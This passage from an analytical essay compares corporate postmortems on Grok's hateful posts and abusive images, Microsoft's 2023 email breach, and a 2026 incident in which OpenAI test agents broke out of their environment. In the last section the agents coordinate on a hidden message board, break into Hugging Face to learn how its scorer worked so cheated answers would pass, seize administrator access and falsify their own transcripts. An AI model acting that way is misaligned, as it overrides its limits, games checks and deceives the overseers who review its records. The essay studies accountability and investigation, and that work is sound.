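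Of the three statements, only the July one resembles a postmortem. *Groks instructies*, a private web page, reproduces the full text. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed a "code path upstream" of the bot, which runs before the language model writes its reply. Old code there added disused instructions to whatever Grok received. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning, and the company switched the bot off at 3:13 PM, about 16 hours after the change.

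xAI then ran ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time to see which part matters. It blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was not "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. By xAI's account, these lines made Grok follow the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, instead of refusing.

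This could well happen without any change to the model. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next word from all the text it is given, which on X includes xAI's instructions, the thread and the user's question. New instructions therefore change the probabilities, even though the model's weights, the numbers set in training that it uses in the calculation, stay the same. Suppose people in a thread are sneering at a Jewish surname. If xAI has told Grok to correct false claims, the most likely reply is a correction. Another sneer becomes much more likely if xAI has instead told Grok to match the thread's tone and not to worry about giving offence.

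xAI's phrase is therefore plausible if it means that nobody had retrained the model that night. It is less convincing as a complete explanation, because the three lines do not mention Jews or Hitler. What a model produces when an operator tells it to be blunt and match the tone depends on its training. A model with stronger training against hate speech might have refused under the same instructions.

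Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was a more likely cause of the posts than a faulty prompt. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he said that relying on one line of a prompt to keep Grok from Nazi rhetoric would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He was speaking before xAI published its explanation, and about a different line, so his doubts apply less directly to the three lines xAI later blamed.

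Some of the posts don't fit xAI's explanation well. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) quotes a reply of 5 July, two days before the update, in which Grok repeated the trope that Jewish people dominate the leadership of Hollywood studios. The instructions revived by the update can't have caused that reply, although it was much milder than those of 8 July and one example doesn't refute xAI's account. Engadget noted that some of the Nazi references on 8 July came without any prompting. The historian Angus Johnston also rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist, antisemitic posts*.

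Three experiments would help to separate the prompt from the model.

| Experiment on the threads of 8 July | Result that would support xAI | Result that would point to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Run the July model with and without the three lines | Hateful replies only with the lines | Hateful replies either way |
| Give the same lines to other companies' models | Similar hateful replies | Refusals |
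| Run the June and July models without the lines | No difference | More hateful replies from the July model |

xAI says it did the first of these, but it published no figures. Outsiders could try the second with any public model. For a proper test they would also need the exact July model, the code that assembled its instructions and the threads as Grok received them, including posts that X has since deleted.

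Even if xAI was right about the three lines, it did not say who had written the old instructions, when Grok had last used them, why code that could restore them was still running, or whether anyone had reviewed the update. In May, xAI had promised that nobody could change the prompt without review. Either reviewers approved the July update without seeing what it would do, or the May rule didn't cover code that alters the prompt indirectly.

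xAI's description of its testing has a similar gap. The company wrote that it tests each new language model on its own and again after connecting it to the bot. But the July update didn't involve a new model, and xAI never said whether a change to the surrounding code went through the same tests. CrowdStrike had likewise described at length how it tested new versions of its sensor, although a pattern file had set off the crash.

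### What outsiders could do with the published prompts

The only remedy of xAI's that outsiders could use directly was the publication of Grok's prompts. Since May 2025, the company has posted them on GitHub, a site where programmers share files and can see earlier versions. In the first prompts released, xAI told Grok it was "extremely skeptical", according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*.

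In July the published prompts gave the public some warning. Over the holiday weekend xAI added instructions for Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported the change on the morning of 8 July, about seven hours before xAI switched the bot off. The published prompts also showed that xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims after the scandal broke, although its long statement never mentions that line.

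Reporters at the New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the different prompts xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder. They did this through Grok's API, the interface for other programs. By 11 July the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, as summarised in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Nobody outside OpenAI could run a comparable test on the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

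But the published record was incomplete. Simon Willison searched its history and did not find the line about offending people who are politically correct, which xAI had blamed for the July posts. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he also pointed out that xAI updated the files by hand, and he urged the company to automate publication.

The missing line doesn't contradict xAI's statement that hidden code added the old instructions. Part of the revived text, including the words "extremely skeptical", matches the prompt published in May, which gives xAI's account some support. But anyone relying on GitHub on the morning of 8 July would have had an incomplete copy of Grok's instructions and would naturally have blamed the line they could see, as many people did.

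A later experiment suggests that the live service could also change without public notice. In October 2025, researchers scored how strongly Grok 4 endorsed a piece of ethnonationalist pseudoscience. On the website, its scores ranged from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. Two weeks later, they were all between 70 and 75. The average through the API was 24.8 both times. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) attributes the shift to an unannounced configuration change, though the researchers found no official documentation of one. Tests through the API, including those by the Times, may therefore not show what ordinary users see.

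Other companies' disclosures have similar gaps. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compared five of Anthropic's published prompts with leaked versions and found that the leaked versions were five to eight times as long. X has released much of the code that selects posts for its users, about 615,000 lines, but *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found that the release omits the language-model prompts and many of the numerical settings that determine what people see.

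Even a complete and current prompt would not reveal how xAI trained the model. A discovery Willison made that same week shows why this matters.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 the day after the Nazi posts. On 11 July Willison asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok's visible reasoning showed it searching X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it then answered "Israel". Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduces the whole trace. Others got the same behaviour, though not every time. In one reported case Grok looked for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

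Willison then checked Grok's instructions, which it readily repeated, and found no mention of Musk. He guessed that Grok could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and so searched for Musk's view when a user asked for its own. Changing "who do you support" to "who should one support" produced a long comparison of both sides, which fits that guess. Willison thought there was a good chance that xAI had not intended this behavior. He was surprised, though, to find the line about politically incorrect claims in Grok 4's prompt after xAI had removed it from Grok 3's.

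Four days later xAI confirmed most of his guess. The company wrote that when users asked the model what it thought, it reasoned that it had no opinion and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI also disclosed a related fault: Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, found jokes about the July scandal and sometimes answered "MechaHitler".

xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison linked to the exact change on GitHub. This was the best of xAI's explanations that year, because it was short, it described a mechanism, and anyone with a subscription could repeat the test. The company also noted in the prompt file that it was working on a fix to the model itself, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's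 views*. The new line was therefore a patch over behaviour that came from the model, so xAI's prompts and its training could both cause trouble.

Later evidence on the Nazi posts is reassuring but limited. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), a simulated user told several chatbots that history judges the Nazis too harshly. Grok condemned Nazism as strongly as the scale allowed at every turn. However, xAI said the bot had failed in threads full of hateful posts, which are a harder test than a single user sympathetic to the Nazis.

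### The sexualised images of January 2026

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found that Grok would alter photographs of real people on request, including by undressing children and placing them in sexual poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images Grok generated and spread on X at 23,000 or more.

X first responded by warning its users. Its Safety account posted that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, and X referred the BBC to that post when asked for comment, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Users wrote the requests, and many of them may have broken the law, but X did not explain in the post why Grok complied, when X learned of it or who had decided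 what the image tool would refuse. In mid-January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

Several news organisations quoted a post in which Grok expressed deep regret over an image of young girls, as though xAI had apologised. Grok wrote the post because a user asked it to apologise. Such posts are not evidence of what xAI knows or accepts, because Grok will also write a defiant refusal to apologise if a user asks for one.

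xAI had helped to create this confusion by publishing company statements from the bot's own account. On 8 July 2025 a post there described efforts to remove the offensive replies. CBS News attributed it to xAI, Engadget to X, and Czopek to Grok. About an hour earlier, the same account had blamed "an earlier model iteration", an explanation that xAI contradicted three days later when it said the model was not at fault.

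In May 2025, Grok questioned how many Jews the Nazis had murdered. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had not clarified whether the change and the remarks were connected. Headlines in the Guardian and TechCrunch attributed the explanation to Grok itself, so it may not have come from anyone at xAI.

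In January 2026 Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. In September Ofcom (2026) warned all platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Ofcom was still issuing updates on the Grok case in mid-October. By then X had begun sending Ofcom quarterly reports on a separate problem, its handling of users' complaints about hate and terrorist content.

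In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation in January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. Private plaintiffs have also sued the company, accusing it of leaving out standard safeguards and training Grok on child abuse images. They have not yet proved these claims.

In January, the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok, an order mentioned in a headline in Lecourrier.vn's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). The Commission then opened a formal investigation but had not reached a decision by early December. The €120 million fine it imposed on X in late 2025 concerned other matters, including the blue checkmarks on accounts. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department has backed X's attempt to overturn that fine, so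 a penalty over Grok could face similar opposition.

The best outside account so far of how X handled the risk from Grok comes from Vergnolle, a legal scholar who studied the reports that X must file under the EU's Digital Services Act. The law requires the largest platforms to assess the dangers their services create. X has published three annual reports, and none mentions Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

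Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. It is unclear whether that team included the staff xAI promised in May 2025 to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. If it did, the promise was never realistic, because two or three people could not have covered every hour of the week and done much else. Vergnolle concludes that xAI removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The staffing figure fits that conclusion but doesn't prove the motive, though the documents the Commission told X to keep might.

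## Microsoft's account of the 2023 email intrusion and the board that corrected it

An official investigation has published a rival to Microsoft's explanation of a 2023 break-in, but none has yet done so for the CrowdStrike, OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI failures. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China read senior US officials' email through Microsoft's cloud service, Exchange Online. Microsoft explained in September how the group had probably got in. Almost seven months later, a government board reported that Microsoft had no evidence for a central part of that explanation.

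The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group targeted the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, among others, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

### How one key opened the mailboxes

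When someone logs in to an email service, an identity system checks the password and issues a token, a digital pass that names the user. It signs the token with a secret private key. The mail server checks the signature with a matching public key and opens the mailbox if the signature is valid. A thief who has the private key can therefore create and sign a token in anyone's name and read that person's mail without a password.

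Storm-0558 had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it still worked in 2023. The mail system for organisations, which the State Department used, should have rejected any token signed with a consumer key. It accepted them because its developers had wrongly assumed that a shared software library checked the type of key. Together, these faults let the group open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

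The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June its security staff saw unusual access to its email, and the next day an alert they had written, called "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. It had given false alarms before, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft. The alert used mailbox-access logs that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. Few if any of the other victims had paid for that licence, and Microsoft could not give them logs for the weeks of the intrusion because it had not collected them.

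### What Microsoft told customers in July

Microsoft published two posts on 11 July, 25 days after the State Department's warning. In the more technical one, Microsoft (2023) reported that the group had forged tokens with a consumer key, reached about 25 organisations and lost access once Microsoft blocked the key. In the other, *Mitigation for China-based threat actor activity*, the company wrote that accountability "starts right here at Microsoft".

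A third post, on 14 July, was more useful to people defending their own networks. Microsoft (2023) listed dozens of internet addresses that the group had used, with dates, and explained how to recognise the group's servers. Security staff could search their records for those addresses without relying on Microsoft's analysis of the cause. The list would have been much less useful in April 2024, when the board's report came out, because the group had stopped using most of the addresses by early July 2023.

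Microsoft also admitted in that post that it had first assumed, wrongly, that malware on customers' devices was stealing genuine tokens. It claimed to have "identified the root cause". That was true of the fault that let a consumer key open an organisation's mail, but Microsoft wrote that it was still investigating how the group had acquired the key.

On 11 July, Microsoft told customers that if it had not contacted them, its investigations indicated that they were unaffected. This assurance was less reliable than it looked, because some victims had received a notice and taken it for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, and learned what had happened only when the FBI called about a month later.

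Outsiders could check part of the July account. The cloud security company Wiz concluded that month that the key could have signed tokens for many more kinds of application than Microsoft had described. The board later agreed that the group could have reached other Microsoft cloud services, although Microsoft was confident from its logs that only Exchange Online was affected. Wiz could determine which kinds of application would accept tokens signed with the key, but it could not investigate how the key had left Microsoft.

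### The crash-dump explanation

Microsoft addressed that question on 6 September in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). It said its technical investigation "has concluded" and described a chain of errors that began with a crash dump, a saved copy of a crashed program's memory. Its crash dumps were supposed to leave out secrets such as keys.

The table compares each step of the explanation with Microsoft's correction of March 2024.

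| Step | Microsoft in September 2023 | Microsoft in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The signing system crashed in April 2021, and the dump contained the key | A finding | It had found no dump containing the key |
| A race condition (a fault that depends on the timing of events) let the key into the dump | A finding, with the fault "corrected" | The fault affected only whether a dump could leave the secure network |
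| Staff moved the dump to the ordinary corporate network | A finding, in line with standard practice | The rules did not forbid this at the time, so it could have happened |
| The group took the key from there, using an engineer's account it had broken into | "The most probable mechanism", with no logs to prove it | Still part of the "leading hypothesis" |

In September, Microsoft expressed doubt only about whether the group had found the key in the corporate network. A careful reader would have concluded that the key had certainly leaked there. Microsoft also said it had corrected the faults that let the key escape, so customers had reason to think it had closed the route.

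In the trade press, TechTarget's *How Storm-0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* treated the crash dump as established, and Computer Weekly wrote that Microsoft had "discovered" how the group took advantage of a rare combination of events. Researchers at Wiz were more cautious. Their *Storm-0558 Update* praised Microsoft's openness but said the company's post raised as many questions as it answered.

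### Six months without a correction

The secretary of homeland security had announced the board's review on 11 August, almost four weeks before the September post, so Microsoft knew when it published that outsiders would ask about the key. The board interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft, the State and Commerce departments, the FBI, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Microsoft's competitors Google, Amazon and Oracle. The board dated its report 20 March 2024, just over seven months after the announcement. The government released it on 2 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*.

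Microsoft told the board in a November 2023 interview that soon after publishing the September post, it had realised parts of the post were inaccurate. It had worked out that a key could have leaked through a crash dump, but it had no evidence that this one had. Its investigators had listed 46 theories, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

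The board asked repeatedly whether Microsoft would correct the post. In November the company had not decided. It later replied in writing that describing its deliberations would reveal legally privileged information. On 5 March 2024 it promised an update "in the near future", and a week later it placed one above the original text. The board noted that the correction came only after its questions. The questions probably prompted the correction, since Microsoft had known about the error for months without fixing it.

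Even Microsoft's correction was grudging, presented as an addendum to "clarify and ensure the accuracy" of the post. Microsoft's leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let the key out and that the group had reached it through the engineer's account. But according to the board, Microsoft had come to consider the crash dump theory no more probable than others. Both could be true if the key had leaked through some other error, but few customers would have worked that out. When Microsoft edited its 14 July post in August 2024 to add a new name for the group, it left in a notice that its investigation of the key was complete.

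Microsoft told the board that the errors were "not material". Brad Smith, the company's president, explained the reasoning to a House committee in June 2024 (Miller, *TRANSCRIPT*, 2024). He said a theory about the cause had changed, but not in a way that gave anyone useful information to act on. This was largely true for most customers, who had nothing to install because Microsoft had already replaced its consumer keys and moved the new ones to a more secure system.

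But a government deciding whether to keep its email with Microsoft needed to know whether the company had found the leak. Robert Silvers, the board's chair, argued in Pell, Silvers and Patja's *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (2024) that customers who think a company knows what went wrong can be more confident that it won't happen again. The board had the better argument, and Smith partly conceded it, telling the committee that Microsoft had updated the post four times, which was "at least one time too few".

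### The decisions behind the stolen key

In its July and September posts, Microsoft called the key "inactive" but did not say that it dated from 2016 or explain why it still worked. Microsoft gave the Cyber Safety Review Board the explanation when the board asked. It had replaced its consumer keys infrequently and by hand until 2021, when the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage and Microsoft stopped replacing the keys altogether. It had automated the task for organisations' accounts and planned to do the same for consumer accounts, but had not done so by 2023. It also had no alert to warn staff about ageing keys.

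This is the kind of organisational cause that Lorin Hochstein had wanted CrowdStrike to explain. Microsoft reasonably paused a process that had just caused an outage, but then left it paused for two years with no replacement and no warning system. That was a decision about priorities, or possibly a failure to make one.

The board could also compare Microsoft with its competitors, and it found that Microsoft lacked controls that other large cloud providers had. Google had linked Storm-0558 to the group behind a 2009 attack on Google and dozens of other companies. After that attack, Google rebuilt its identity system to record each token it issues, where possible, so that the system can reject a forged token with no matching record even if the signature is valid. Amazon and Oracle had different protections. Microsoft could not easily have made this comparison itself, because the comparison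 depended on what its competitors told the board in private.

The interviews with victims revealed problems that Microsoft's posts had left out. On the company's initial advice, British investigators spent their first two days collecting victims' devices, especially iPhones and iPads, to look for stolen tokens. The Commerce Department could not fully assess its losses because Microsoft gave it only part of the relevant logs.

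The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". Its seven reasons vary in strength. The unreplaced key, the missing controls and the uncorrected post are direct evidence of how the company set priorities. The board also cited a separate Russian intrusion, disclosed in January 2024, which it had not investigated, and the number of people who depend on Microsoft. That dependence is a good reason to demand better security, but it is weak evidence about the culture inside the company.

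### Microsoft's response

In *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, Smith (2024) accepted responsibility for every issue in the report "without equivocation or hesitation". Sixteen of the board's 25 recommendations applied to Microsoft, and the company said it would carry out all 16. It said it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security work, some of which had begun before the report. It would also give organisations six months of logs at no extra cost, a change it had begun in 2023.

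Microsoft also tied executives' pay to security. For its 16 most senior people, a third of the individual-performance portion of their bonuses would depend on security. When a congressman asked how large that portion was, Smith guessed 15 or 20% of cash pay. On that estimate, security would determine about 5 to 7% of an executive's cash pay, and a smaller share of total pay including stock.

Smith disputed at least one of the board's criticisms, that Microsoft had drifted away from Bill Gates's 2002 instruction to put security before new features. Asked about this at the hearing, Smith said there had been no such drift, and suggested that other employees had come to rely too much on the company's security specialists.

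### How far the board could see

The board had no subpoena power, so it depended on Microsoft's cooperation. The board's most damaging finding, that Microsoft had known for months that its post was wrong, came from Microsoft's admission. Silvers said Microsoft had answered every question to the best of its ability but that some companies had refused to cooperate in an earlier review. If Microsoft had refused too, the board could still have reported what the victims and competitors knew, but it might never have learned that the crash-dump evidence didn't exist. Smith told the committee that the next company might be less willing to share everything.

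Smith also thought it was probably a mistake to appoint people who worked for a reviewed company's competitors. Four members, including the deputy chair from Google, had stepped aside from this review, and 12 took part, according to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). The acting deputy chair, Dmitri Alperovitch, had co-founded CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft in security software and was one of the 20 organisations the board interviewed. By then he ran a think tank, and government ethics lawyers had cleared all 12 members. Nothing suggests that rivalry shaped the findings, but a company that disliked them could easily raise the suspicion.

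The board was also not fully independent of the Department of Homeland Security, and ProPublica pointed out that it had no dedicated funding. Readers have to trust much of its report without being able to check the sources, because many footnotes contain only "Anonymized" or "Microsoft, Board Meeting". The NTSB, by contrast, puts interview transcripts in a public docket.

The report contains at least one apparent mistake. The board wrote that Microsoft disabled the stolen key on 24 June, but elsewhere it wrote that Microsoft discovered on 26 June that the group was using it. In its July post, Microsoft said it blocked tokens signed with the key in its webmail service on 27 June and finished replacing the key on 29 June. Those dates are more plausible because they follow the discovery. The error is minor, but Microsoft's early account is the better source for this part of the timeline.

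The board asked CISA to check each year which of its recommended protections the large cloud providers were using. The board could not follow up itself for long, because the government dismissed its members in January 2025, as Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported. It also left open the main technical question of how the key was stolen. Microsoft no longer had logs that could show this, so even a subpoena could not have produced them.

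## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents: company reports and outside investigators

Microsoft could not work out how it had lost its signing key, because it no longer had the logs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had more records than anyone could read. It held over a thousand transcripts from AI agents that had helped to break into another company, and the agents had falsified some of them. (A transcript is the recorded messages, reasoning and tool use of one agent's run.)

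The other company was Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a very persistent research model that it never meant to release. In July, agents running on these models left their isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and three outside researchers published their own the same day. No company in the earlier cases had invited outsiders to investigate and let them publish what they found.

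### From the first warnings to the reports

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The date of the conference talk comes from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unsanctioned message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
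| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, and they let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken over an internal system |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
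| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe the incident at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish their reports |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, just as the State Department had noticed the 2023 email intrusion before Microsoft did. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same break-in.

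### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI (2026) published its first disclosure a day after it found evidence that its own agents were involved. It identified GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed research model, said it had reduced their safeguards for the test, and called its findings preliminary. The disclosure gave other AI companies a reason to check their own tests. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta had both disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

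On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The next day, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune (2026) reported that when Hugging Face published a 23-page account in late July, OpenAI added seven points to its own post.

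OpenAI left out a good deal on two of those points. It wrote that no model planned for upcoming release had helped exploit Hugging Face. In August it disclosed that on 19 July another internal model, from the same family as its next model, Astra, had regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI also wrote in July that it had found no other activity as severe or extensive as the Hugging Face break-in. But on 19 July agents had gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster, and OpenAI staff started closing off their access the next day. Both July statements may be accurate if they refer only to attacks on other companies. OpenAI publicly described the damage to its own infrastructure at the conference in August.

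OpenAI's first explanation of why the agents broke into Hugging Face was also incomplete. In July it wrote that they had done so to get the solutions to their test. The outside researchers found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and broke in mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that it would accept answers they had obtained by cheating. Hiding the solutions better would therefore not have removed the main reason for the break-in.

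OpenAI's two publications of 26 August differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In the technical report, the company still describes the agents as trying to steal solutions. In its summary post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it adds that many agents kept attacking days after they had found the correct answer. A day later, Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, still gave the first explanation, that the agents had attacked to obtain the answers.

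### The terms of the outside investigation

Two of the outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and worked under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their investigation in detail.

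| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits |
| Payment | None, but free use of OpenAI's models, of which they used roughly $400,000 worth |
| Dates | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
| Questions | Seven, all about the agents and the test |
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, supplied by OpenAI |
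| Main model | No access |
| Wording | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
| OpenAI's report | Not shown to them before publication, and not theirs to confirm |

The seven questions were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed. The first six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations in a post that also urged AI companies to log these incidents, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI asked for the seventh.

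Under the agreement, the outside investigators could study what the agents had done but not the organisational causes at OpenAI. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and remedies were adequate. These exclusions restricted the investigators more than the agreed dates did. For example, OpenAI's staff had let the test continue on 27 June, which was within the agreed period, but the investigators had no remit to ask why.

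OpenAI had a broad right to redact because nearly everything the investigators saw was non-public. It limited the public report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over a hundred, and it removed some information about how the main model had been trained and used. The investigators stated on the first page that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to take their word for that, but earlier postmortems gave readers less assurance.

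OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. They disclosed that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They also said that knowing their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Few investigators admit to this kind of pressure, but readers cannot tell which passages it changed.

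METR and Redwood worked under looser terms in 2026 than METR had in an earlier review for OpenAI. When METR reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on an open-weight model, its nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI's approval of the published text (METR, 2025). In 2026 OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood could describe the scope and terms of their work.

### Why the fuller evidence came late

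OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. During that visit, which began on the evening of 29 July, it gave the investigators about 80 transcripts it had selected and about 150,000 message board entries. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and all 1.2 million entries. The full set of entries arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

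On 3 August the outside investigators proposed a broader set of data. They also offered to go ahead with the data they had if the report made its limits clear. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting the rest would have taken substantial time. On 5 and 6 August the investigators asked how OpenAI had put the data together.

Wijk and colleagues checked whether the transcripts were complete by comparing them with a second record, the message board. Agents had written every message on the board, so a full set of transcripts should show an agent writing each one. The researchers picked messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI then ran a larger version of the test and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

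OpenAI invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time a simple search had selected every run in which an agent appeared to have used the main message board. The investigators repeated their test on 100 random messages of all kinds and found the likely author of 99 in the transcripts. If the transcripts had included the authors' runs for only 90% of messages, a result that good would occur about once in 3,000 samples. An AI model did the matching, so some matches could be wrong, but such errors could not explain so large an improvement over the first set.

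Some transcripts were still missing part of a run or ended early. The investigators estimate that they had records of slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The third visit changed the report a great deal. The investigators learned for the first time that agents had succeeded in falsifying records, and Greenblatt later wrote that their understanding of the agents' aims had "shifted greatly", according to Jackson and Ford. If OpenAI had published the first draft in early August, the outside report would have been based on a minority of the evidence and would have lacked some of the most important findings.

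### An OpenAI model read most of the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so three people could not have read them in six days. They gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, chose examples and wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand, and Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". For three of the twelve searches, the investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from the final visit.

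GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators ran a second check, the model suggested that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

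The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the agents' misconduct, even though about 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on the same model. They saw no instance of the model lying to them but wrote that they could not rule it out. Using another company's model would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor or run the competitor's model on its own premises.

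### What the outsiders found

According to the outside report, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another on the message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on the research model.

The investigators also found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, although agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. At most about 50 stayed out. In its summary post, OpenAI quotes several agents that declined or objected, and concludes that some ethical limits could still hold. The quotations are real, but without the investigators' figures a reader could easily think refusal was common.

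A search for agents that tried to warn a human found between three and six that briefly considered it but did nothing.

Forlini had noticed that OpenAI's report did not include the prompt its researchers gave the agents, but the investigators summarize it. The prompt told each agent to attack its test program through one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length, so they knew about it when they broke it.

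Both reports give similar answers to the seventh question, which OpenAI had added. The designers of the test estimate that 30–40% of its programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent with an impossible task and a lot of time was much more likely to look for a way to cheat. This helps explain the agents' behaviour, though OpenAI itself chose to run the test with reduced safeguards.

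### What falsified transcripts mean for an investigator

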